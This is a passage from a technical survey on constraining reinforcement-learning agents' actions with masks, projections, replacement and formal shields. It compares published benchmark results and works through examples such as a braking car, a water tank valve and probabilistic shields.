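The 2025 flow performed worse when it used a learned constraint. In the two spaceship tasks from Dalal and colleagues' experiments, it used the same kind of linear model as the safety layer, and about 12% and 11% of training episodes ended in a violation. The safety layer, which left a margin at the boundary, had no violations in evaluation.

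### What each method needs from the allowed set

| Method | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Alpha-projection and radial squashing | An interior point with a straight path to every allowed action, and the distance to the boundary |
| Ray mask | A convex set with a computable center and boundary |
| Generator mask | A zonotope with the same number of generators in every state |
| Truncation | A box for exact formulas, or a set that boxes can approximate |
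| Rejection sampling | A test of whether an action is allowed |
| Flow trained on examples | A way to sample allowed actions |
| Flow trained on violations | A measure of how far an action exceeds the limits |

A convex set with an interior always has a suitable point for the ray methods, but the allowed set for the valve that must be either closed or at least 20% open does not. Truncation and rejection sampling can handle that kind of set if the policy gives enough probability to one of its parts.

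Constraints that require whole numbers or exact totals are harder to handle. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) points out that operations research problems often have both, while standard policies are designed for a short list of actions or a simple box. If a policy must distribute exactly 150 bikes among five stations, a continuous distribution has zero probability of proposing the right total, so rejection sampling would never finish. Hung and colleagues' version of this task accepts any total within five bikes of 150.

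## Choosing a method from the head-to-head benchmarks

More than one method usually suits a given set of allowed actions, so a builder also has to compare returns and computing time. Two benchmarks published in 2023 tested many methods under common conditions. The recommended method was projection inside the environment in one and replacement in the other.

### Thirteen algorithms on robots with torque and power limits

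Kasaura and colleagues compared nine versions of TD3 and four of SAC on four simulated robots: a two-joint arm, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running robot called HalfCheetah. They tested 12 limits on the joint torques. One limit was constant, and the other 11 depended on joint speeds or angles. They trained each combination with ten random seeds for 300,000 or a million steps. The table gives average returns for four of the limits.

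| Method | Arm, torque limit | HalfCheetah, power limit | Hopper, power and torque limits | Walker, power and torque limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic trained on executed actions, projection ignored in the policy update | −4.65 | 6,062 | 987 | 856 |
| The same with a penalty | 9.90 | 6,759 | 2,245 | 931 |
| TD3, projection in the environment | 17.81 | 8,255 | 3,179 | 3,959 |
| The same with a penalty | 19.70 | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,102 |
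| TD3, Frank-Wolfe | 19.70 | 6,213 | 1,785 | 3,408 |
| TD3, alpha-projection | 18.46 | 9,165 | 3,260 | 3,377 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 18.76 | 8,736 | 3,251 | 3,467 |
| SAC, projection in the environment | 18.84 | 9,448 | 3,257 | 3,828 |
| The same with a penalty | 19.45 | 9,973 | 2,992 | 4,127 |
| SAC, alpha-projection | 18.97 | 9,646 | 2,867 | 4,105 |
| SAC, radial squashing | 15.69 | 7,904 | 3,300 | 3,961 |

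In the top row, the critic was trained only on executed actions, which is the mismatch described earlier. The arm's torque limit, $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 0.05$, is a disc that covers 3.9% of the action range, so the critic has no data for the other 96%. Training it on proposed actions instead raised the return from −4.65 to 17.81.

A loose limit can hide this error. Under the loosest power limit on the same arm, the mismatched version scored 17.59, about the same as TD3 with no added limit (17.57).

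Penalizing proposed actions for how far they exceeded the limits raised the average return for 10 of the 12 limits with TD3 and 9 of the 12 with SAC, though many of these gains were within the standard errors. Under the arm's tightest power limit, the penalty lowered SAC's return from 18.78 to 15.82. Kasaura and colleagues recommend SAC with the projection in the environment, with or without the penalty, as a first choice because it was often among the top three and is easy to build.

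The benchmark also suggests that much of the Frank-Wolfe method's original lead came from weak baselines. In Lin and colleagues' 2021 tests on HalfCheetah with this same power limit, the method scored more than twice as high as projection alone. Kasaura and colleagues obtained a similar Frank-Wolfe score, but TD3 with the projection in the environment scored about a third higher.

Two choices in the experiment may have affected the rankings. The researchers used settings that others had tuned for the same robots without the added limits, and retuned only the Frank-Wolfe step size. They also scored each run by its best saved policy, which hides any later collapse in training.

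### The cost of an optimization layer

An optimization layer has to project an action for every state in each training batch, not just one action per environment step. With batches of 100 states and one update per step, it has to solve at least 100 times as many projection problems.

This made the layer too slow for Kasaura and colleagues to run with the usual batch sizes on the three larger robots. They reduced the batch to 16 for an additional comparison, which gave these returns with TD3:

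| Method | HalfCheetah, power limit | Hopper, power limit | Walker, power limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in the environment with a penalty | 6,787 | 3,247 | 3,767 |
| Optimization layer | 7,053 | 3,154 | 2,837 |
| Optimization layer with a penalty | 7,306 | 3,290 | 3,292 |
| Radial squashing | 7,387 | 3,221 | 4,013 |

The layer had no consistent advantage, and reducing the batch size itself hurt performance. With its usual batch size, the penalized environment version scored 8,475 on HalfCheetah and 4,898 on the walker, well above the layer's scores with a batch size of 16. Alpha-projection and radial squashing were faster than the layer but, with SAC, still had a runtime overhead of 140–150% compared with the penalized environment version.

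The layers in this test used cvxpylayers. A faster solver or a tuned remedy like those of Markgraf and colleagues may change the ranking.

### Replacement, projection and masking on a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three kinds of filter on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five algorithms, again with ten seeds each: TD3, SAC, deep Q-learning (DQN), PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions. Their main form of replacement draws a random action from the allowed set. The table gives the trained policies' average rewards on the quadrotor, where values closer to zero are better. The last row averages the five algorithms.

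| Algorithm | Random replacement | With a penalty | Projection | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Average | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.21 |

Replacement was better on average, but projection did better with continuous PPO when there was no penalty. That gap was no larger than the variation between runs. Masking gave TD3 its best result (−0.16) but did worse than both replacement and projection with continuous PPO (−0.43) and DQN (−0.15). The continuous mask required the allowed set to be a box centred in the full range, which can exclude many safe actions.

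No filtered agent violated the safety limits. Without a filter, the three algorithms with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96%, but discrete PPO learned to avoid violations and scored −0.11, the same as its best filtered version. On the pendulum, replacement and projection differed by no more than 0.01 for four of the five algorithms, so the overall ranking depends almost entirely on the quadrotor results.

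In the experiments, continuous PPO's reward on the pendulum fell from −0.06 to −1.14 when it learned from the projected action that was executed instead of the action it had proposed. The same change did not reduce TD3's reward. This agrees with the rule that PPO needs the proposed action's log-probability.

Krasowski and colleagues also tested replacement with a fixed fallback. With a penalty, it averaged −0.19 over the five algorithms, which put it between random replacement and projection. Without a penalty, it averaged −0.23, about the same as projection. The survey also cites a 2023 study of energy systems in which a fallback outperformed random replacement, so neither kind of replacement is always better.

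### Why the rankings disagree

Markgraf and colleagues describe Kasaura's benchmark as covering deterministic policies and static limits, but it also includes SAC and 11 limits that depend on the state. A more important difference between the benchmarks is that a torque limit restricts only the current action, while an action on the quadrotor must also leave the drone in a state from which it can stay safe.

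Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting a forbidden action to the edge of the allowed set often left few allowed actions at the next step, and that projecting several in a row could leave almost none. A replacement chosen at random from the allowed set usually falls further inside it.

Random replacement also discourages forbidden proposals without an explicit penalty. Suppose the allowed range is 0 to 1 and an action's value equals its size. If the agent proposes 1.5, projection executes 1, the best allowed action, so the agent loses nothing. Random replacement executes 0.5 on average, so the agent does better by proposing 1. This may explain why, on the quadrotor, the filter changed 52% of SAC's actions with projection but only 5% with replacement.

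The location of the best action probably matters too, because projection to the edge of the allowed range does less harm when the best action is near that edge. A robot trying to run fast may need all the power it is allowed, while a hovering drone rarely needs an extreme command.

The penalties also differed. Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a constant whenever the filter intervened. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant ones. The quadrotor results may therefore understate how well projection can perform with a well-chosen penalty.

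### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later tests on the same robots support projection in the environment as a baseline. Brahmanage and colleagues compared their flow model with the penalized TD3 and SAC versions over ten seeds and found similar returns, but the flow model needed far fewer corrections. Across six convex limits, 0.3% to 5% of its actions were forbidden during training, compared with 3% to 47% for SAC with projection and 4% to 85% for TD3 with projection.

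The baseline did worse when Hung and colleagues applied it to network traffic and bike sharing. In the network task, after training, only 4% of the actions proposed by SAC with projection were allowed, and none of those proposed by the deterministic version were. Both versions had poor returns. Hung and colleagues' rejection-sampling method learned better policies in these tasks and also did better on the robot tasks, although they used only five seeds.

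The small size of the allowed set alone does not explain the failure. If each of three stations can receive 0 to 40 bikes, about 7% of allocations have a total within five bikes of 90. In the robot-arm task, the allowed disc covers an even smaller share of the action range, yet penalized projection scored well. The resource limits also create corners where many proposals project to the same action, which may make learning harder.

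Hung and colleagues also added a projection to FOCOPS, an algorithm designed to keep an average cost below a limit. This version scored worse than their method on all eight tasks, so an algorithm for long-run costs is a poor substitute for one designed for limits on each action.

When the constraint is learned, its errors affect every method. In the two spaceship tasks with a learned linear model, the spaceship hit a wall more often with the other methods than with Brahmanage and colleagues' flow. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended this way.

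| Method | Corridor | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized projection with TD3 | 54% | 52% |
| Penalized projection with SAC | 24% | 14% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 90% | 92% |
| Flow trained on violations | 12% | 11% |

Dalal and colleagues' safety layer had avoided violations in these tasks when it used a margin at the constraint boundary, so anyone using a learned constraint should test a wider margin before switching to a more complicated method.

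Action replacement's reputation still depends heavily on the 2023 benchmark, which *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites for the claim that replacement performs best. The masks that Stolz and colleagues tested in 2024 clearly beat random replacement on only two of four tasks.

*X-Safe* (2026) applies a ray mask to learned policies for robot arms. The mask reduced performance by 7% compared with the unprotected policy, while RAIL, another filter with formal collision guarantees, reduced it by 20%. The choice of fallback made a larger difference. Replacing the original fallback with one that stops the arm reduced performance from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

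### Computing time after training

Hung and colleagues also timed a million decisions by each trained policy, including any final projection.

| Method | Two-joint arm | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized projection, deterministic policy | 71 s | 99 s | 212 s |
| Penalized projection with SAC | 303 s | 175 s | 254 s |
| Frank-Wolfe | 67 s | 89 s | 180 s |
| Flow trained on examples | 71 s | 103 s | 211 s |
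| Rejection sampling | 45 s | 62 s | 57 s |

The slowest entry takes 0.3 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for most robots, so for simple limits like these, speed matters mainly during training. Nonconvex limits are more demanding. With two such limits, Brahmanage and colleagues' flow trained about ten times as fast as the projection and Frank-Wolfe methods, not counting the time needed to train the flow itself.

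Reducing a continuous action space to a few discrete actions means masking takes little computation, because there are fewer actions to check, but it can remove useful actions. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study in which a masked agent with three actions reached its goal less often than an agent with continuous actions and projection.

### A starting point for each kind of problem

In the table, "measured" means researchers compared the method with alternatives on that kind of problem. "Inferred" means the recommendation follows from the method's requirements or from results with a related algorithm.

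| Actions and limits | Learning algorithm | Time budget | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of actions with rules that are quick to check | PPO | Any | Masking | Measured against penalties in games |
| A list of actions with rules that are quick to check | Q-learning | Any | Masking of both the choice and the target | Inferred; replacement scored higher on the quadrotor |
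| A list with slow safety checks | Any | Tight | Replacement with a tested fallback | Inferred |
| Continuous actions with a fixed range for each component | TD3 or SAC | Any | Tanh, scaled to the range | Inferred from standard practice |
| Continuous actions with convex torque or power limits | TD3 or SAC | Tight | Projection in the environment, with and without a penalty | Measured by Kasaura and colleagues |
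| Continuous actions with convex limits | TD3 | Generous | Projection in the policy with a distance loss or penalty critic | Measured by Markgraf and colleagues |
| Continuous actions with convex limits | PPO | Tight | Projection in the environment, learning from proposed actions | Inferred from A2C |
| Continuous actions in a convex set with a known centre and boundary | PPO | Moderate | Ray mask | Measured on four tasks, with mixed results |
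| Resource allocation with totals and capacities | SAC | Tight | Rejection sampling with a penalty for rejected proposals | Measured by Hung and colleagues |
| Continuous actions with a nonconvex limit and a measurable violation | SAC | Enough to train a flow first | Flow trained on violations, followed by a projection | Measured by Brahmanage and colleagues on two tasks |
| Continuous actions that must keep future states safe | TD3 or SAC | Tight | Replacement with a penalty | Measured by Krasowski and colleagues, mainly on one quadrotor |

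## What these filters guarantee compared with a formal shield

A mask or projection guarantees that every executed action lies in the allowed set. How much protection this gives depends on how the builder worked out the set.

Suppose a car has 6 free cells between it and a wall and is moving at 2 cells per step. At each step, the agent changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves by its new speed. One filter allows any action that does not take the car past the last free cell on that step. If the agent accelerates, the car moves 3 cells and has 3 left. If the agent then keeps its speed, the car uses those 3 cells and is next to the wall, still at speed 3. Even braking would move it 2 more cells, so no action is safe.

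A second filter also checks the stopping distance. A car at speed $v$ that brakes as hard as it can moves $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1$ more cells, so with $d$ free cells it can stop in time only if

$$d \ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

The second filter allows an action only if the resulting state meets this condition.

| State | Action | Resulting state | Cells needed to stop | First filter | Second filter |
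|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cells, speed 2 | +1 | 3 cells, speed 3 | 3 | Allows | Allows |
| 3 cells, speed 3 | 0 | 0 cells, speed 3 | 3 | Allows | Forbids |
| 3 cells, speed 3 | −1 | 1 cell, speed 2 | 1 | Allows | Allows |
| 1 cell, speed 2 | −1 | 0 cells, speed 1 | 0 | Allows | Allows |
| 0 cells, speed 1 | −1 | 0 cells, speed 0 | 0 | Allows | Allows |

After the first acceleration, the second filter allows only braking, and the car stops in the last free cell. Either filter could mask the three actions, project to the nearest allowed change of speed, or replace a disallowed action with braking, so the difference in safety comes entirely from the allowed set.

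### Computing the safe states as a game

For the car, a line of algebra gives the safe states. Alshiekh and colleagues compute them automatically for more complicated rules, in three steps:

1. The designer writes the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. A program translates it into an automaton, a small machine that reads the history step by step and enters an error state when the history breaks a rule.
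2. The designer supplies an abstraction, a finite model of what can follow each action. It must include everything the real environment can do, and may include more.
3. The program combines the two into a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome the abstraction permits. The agent wins if the automaton never reaches the error state.

To solve the game, the program starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that do not break the specification and repeatedly removes dead ends:

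$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action leads only to states in } W_k \,\}$$

When no more states can be removed, the remaining states form the *winning region*. The shield allows exactly those actions that lead into this region whatever the environment does. For the car at speed 3, the first round removes the states with 0 or 1 free cells, because even braking moves the car 2 cells. The second round removes the state with 2 free cells, because braking there leads to a state with 0 free cells at speed 2, which the first round removed. The state with 3 free cells stays, as the formula predicts.

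In one of the paper's examples, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch. For closing, the designer writes this as

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

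The game has 602 states. The resulting shield uses two thresholds that do not appear in the specification. It prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill a tank that holds 94. It also prevents the valve from closing when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres.

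Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the abstraction is right, the specification holds at every step and the shield always allows at least one action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. This result also depends on the abstraction. The shield forbids opening the valve at 94 litres even if the real outflow never drops to zero, in which case opening it may be harmless.

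Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe shielding as ensuring provable safety. The proof applies to the model, and the algorithm explicitly counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent. If a leak raises the outflow to 2 litres per second and the agent closes the valve at 4 litres, the tank is empty after two seconds, while the three-second rule still keeps the valve closed.

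### The same proof for masks and projections

Krasowski and colleagues state the guarantee in a form that applies to any filter. An action is *verified* in a state if a checking procedure has shown that every possible next state is safe and has a verified action. A state is verified if it has at least one verified action. An agent that starts in a verified state has a verified action, and any such action leads to another verified state, so by induction the agent stays safe until the end of the episode.

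The builder can obtain verified actions from a *control invariant set*, a set of safe states that each have at least one action that keeps the system in the set, whatever disturbance occurs. At run time, the filter only checks that the next state lies in the set, but the guarantee covers all later steps. The states that satisfy the car's stopping-distance formula form the largest such set that avoids the wall.

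The induction requires only that the executed action be verified, so a mask, projection or replacement gives the same guarantee as a synthesized shield for the same set, as long as the filter stays on.

For their quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues describe the invariant set by linear limits, $C s \le q$. The states that could follow an action form a zonotope with centre $c$ and generator matrix $G$, and the action is verified if

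$$C c + |C G|\,\mathbf{1} \le q$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The second term is the most that the disturbances can add. Suppose one of the limits is a height of 1 metre and wind can shift the drone by 0.05 metres. An action with a predicted height of 0.93 metres passes this check, since 0.98 is below 1, but one with a predicted height of 0.97 fails. If the model is linear, the centre depends linearly on the action, so the condition becomes a set of linear limits on the action. An optimization layer can then project onto them.

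Some filters, such as the one on the Crazyflie quadrotor, search for a plan that respects the limits and ends in a known safe set, instead of computing an invariant set for every state. If the search finds no new plan at the next step, the filter can continue with the old one. For the car with 3 free cells at speed 3, the plan is to brake three times.

An invariant set can be smaller than necessary. The condition $d \ge v^2$ also defines an invariant set for the car, because braking always preserves it. A filter based on this condition is just as safe, but it forbids the first acceleration and never lets the car use the last free cell. Krasowski and colleagues note that a verification method may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

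The safety proof holds whichever verified action replaces a rejected one, so the designer can choose the replacement based on performance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that chooses among safe actions by simulating their consequences, instead of picking one at random or using a fixed fallback. In the paper's gridworld experiments, even short predictions could be enough to find the optimal path.

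### Rules that depend on the past

The water level alone does not show whether the valve has been open for three seconds. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) handles rules that depend on such history by giving each action a formula that refers only to the present and the past. The mask allows an action if its formula is true.

The program can store one bit for each part of a formula instead of the whole history, because whether each part is true now depends only on the current facts and on which parts were true one step earlier.

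One of their tests is a boat race on a small grid, with a checkpoint on each of the four sides. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned to move back and forth over a single checkpoint, and it ended at zero on the researchers' measure of clockwise moves minus counterclockwise ones. The mask allows a move west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one. The program tracks this with a single bit, which it sets to 1 at those two checkpoints and to 0 at the other two. With similar rules for the other directions, the masked agent learned to complete laps correctly.

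The policy needs these bits in its input because the same square can allow different actions at different times. Varricchione and colleagues prove that, with this input, the agent can still learn the best policy the mask permits. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise give the learner the shield's internal state, and their convergence argument depends on it.

A pure-past mask adds a number of bits proportional to the length of its formulas, while the time to synthesize a shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. But the mask's designer has to work out the condition for each action by hand, including the limits of 93 and 4 litres. If the designer wrote 95 instead of 93, the tank could overflow.

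Varricchione and colleagues prove that, given the same information, their masks can express any restriction that a shield can. The proof constructs the formulas from a finished shield, so it doesn't show how to find the right conditions without one.

A hand-written rule can easily go wrong, as the paper's formulas for the tank show. As printed, they apply the limits of 93 and 4 litres to keeping the valve in position as well as to switching it. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. The mask then blocks both actions, because the level is too high to leave the valve open and three seconds have not passed, so it cannot close. The designer can fix this by letting an open valve stay open up to 97 litres and a closed valve stay closed down to 2, and applying the stricter limits only when the valve switches. The paper assumes that at least one action is always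 available, but the designer has to check this.

### Four sources of the allowed set

The table compares a mask based on game rules, a linear constraint learned from data, a control invariant set and a synthesized shield.

| | Game rules | Learned linear constraint | Invariant set | Synthesized shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | The rules | Logged steps | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | A finite model of all possible outcomes |
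| Horizon | The current action | The next step | All later steps | All later steps, including rules about history |
| Effect of a model error | An illegal move, or the loss of a legal one | The signal can cross its limit | The proof no longer applies | The proof no longer applies |
| Computing cost | Usually small | A few operations per step | Often high in advance, then a check or small optimization per step | Often high in advance, then a lookup per step |
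| Excess caution | None if the rules are exact | Depends on the slack | Grows with the disturbance bounds and the simplicity of the set's shape | Grows with the coarseness of the model |

A game-rule mask guarantees only that moves are legal, and a legal move can still lose the game. Krasowski and colleagues point out that Huang and Ontañón's analysis assumes the set of allowed actions is already known, an assumption that typically holds only in games and gridworlds.

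The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues looks one step ahead, like the car's first filter, and relies on slack to allow for inertia. Krasowski and colleagues class it with methods that give probabilistic guarantees, but this overstates its guarantee, because the layer predicts a single value for the signal and does not calculate the probability of exceeding the limit.

Whether a stronger guarantee is practical often depends on how much computation it needs. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a standard way to compute safe sets, works for sets of almost any shape but becomes infeasible with more than about four state variables. The computation for set-based reachability analysis usually grows polynomially with the number of variables, but the builder can use only certain shapes of set.

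The time needed to solve a shield's game is proportional to the number of states, which grows quickly. A car with 100 positions and 10 speeds has 1,000 states, and two such cars have a million combinations. A good abstraction leaves out most of this detail. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car, and its only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took 2 seconds to synthesize, and the car never crashed.

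A builder can also test the model while the system runs. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe filters with a second monitor that compares each observed step with what the model permits. If they don't match, the operator learns that the proof no longer applies, although the warning may come too late to prevent a violation.

### When outcomes are uncertain

A worst-case model can rule out almost everything. Suppose the car's brakes fail with probability 0.01 each time they are used, leaving its speed unchanged. A classical shield has to assume that they could fail every time, so no moving car is in the winning region. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) describes this weakness and studies shields that instead limit the probability of a violation.

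From 6 free cells at speed 2, the crash risk depends strongly on the first action. These figures assume that the agent brakes at every later step:

| First action | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| −1 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| +1 | About 3 in 100 |

A shield that allows a risk of up to 1% would forbid only the acceleration. But limiting the risk of each action separately does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of an accident. Common probabilistic shields check actions this way, and Heck and colleagues show that such shields do not guarantee any overall level of safety.

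They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both keep the total risk below a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and one that certainly causes harm, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always causes harm. The shield observes only the room the agent is in, so it must either allow the harmful action in both rooms, which lets a policy exceed the limit, or forbid it in at least one, which interferes with a safe policy.

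Heck and colleagues aim for shields that cannot allow any more policies without exceeding the risk limit. They build each shield from recorded histories and actions, starting cautiously and adding permissions that keep the total risk within the limit. The shields were safe and considerably more permissive than the alternatives, but they can need many recorded histories.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe and, in its exact form, admits every safe policy. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because their agent must also specify how it divides its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the example, it could assign a permitted risk of 100% to the first room and 0% to the second, which averages 50%. This gives the shield the information about the other room that an ordinary shield lacks. It also makes the action space larger, since the policy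 must choose a risk budget along with each action.

### Shields for models learned from data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also address unknown transition probabilities. They estimate a range for each probability from samples and build the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The table applies their formula to a single probability for the car's brakes, at 95% confidence, when every braking test has succeeded.

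| Successful braking tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Worst-case crash risk after accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 67% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |

A shield based on the observed average would use a failure rate of zero in all three cases and allow the acceleration. The ranges must be wider for a whole model because the method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the unknown probabilities. Samples alone also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so the method needs either a list of possible transitions or a known minimum probability for any transition that can occur.

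The researchers tested this on media streaming, a gridworld with bombs and a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on averages often missed the required safety level when they had few or moderate numbers of samples. The worst-case shields met it, but with few samples they gave lower returns, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield at all. The guarantee comes from the proof, since 15 test episodes for each training run are too few to confirm a very low violation rate. Collecting the samples also required a simulator that could run every action in every state.

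*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how the guarantee weakens as knowledge of the model decreases. Its agent trains a backup policy to avoid violations and a task policy to earn reward. The filter executes the task policy's action only if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup is below that step's limit. These limits add up to no more than the total permitted risk. With a total of 1% over 50 steps, each step gets 0.02%. At the start, the car could then brake or keep its speed but not accelerate.

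If the transition probabilities are known, this method guarantees the limit from the first training step. If the agent estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical and the program checks risk over a finite horizon. If the agent learns the risk directly, without a model, the estimates provably converge, but early ones can be wrong. These results cover problems small enough to store a value for every state. The version for deep reinforcement learning gives guarantees only if its learned model is well calibrated, though it reliably reduced violations in the experiments. Similarly, the guarantee *ProSh* (2025) gives during training depends on the accuracy of a learned critic, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

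Software can produce the model when a simulator's code contains the rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates a model from a gridworld with one function call and synthesizes a shield from it. In a world where the agent can slip into lava, shielded agents with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 had only a few violations, while an unshielded agent kept having them throughout training. The tool removes most of the modelling work in a simulator, but a physical machine has no code from which to generate the model.

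### Harms outside the specification

Even with a perfect model and a correct proof, a shield enforces only the rules it is given. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the other stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent never broke either rule. Neither rule covers enemies, so the shield would not stop the submarine from running into one.

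Designers sometimes deliberately leave a harm out of a specification because no action could prevent it. According to Krasowski and colleagues, specifications in practice often require only "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable violations that others cause. A car can therefore satisfy such a specification and still be in a serious collision.

Varricchione and colleagues tested a simulated robot that serves food and drinks at a party. Their mask keeps it from serving alcohol to children or giving anyone a second snack or drink. A comparison agent that only received extra reward for following the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times. The mask needs correct information about who is a child, and it has no rule about allergies, so the robot could serve peanuts to an allergic guest without breaking any rule.

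Watching a trained agent in simulation can reveal some missing rules, as the boat that moved back and forth over one checkpoint shows. After adding a rule, the builder may have to recompute the allowed set. Suppose the car must also never stop, because traffic is behind it. The car can easily follow either rule alone, by braking for the wall or by keeping its speed at 1 or more. But if the builder simply combines the two filters, the car can reach the last free cell at speed 1, where one filter allows only braking and the other forbids it. Solving the game with both rules reveals this conflict in advance, because the winning region is empty.
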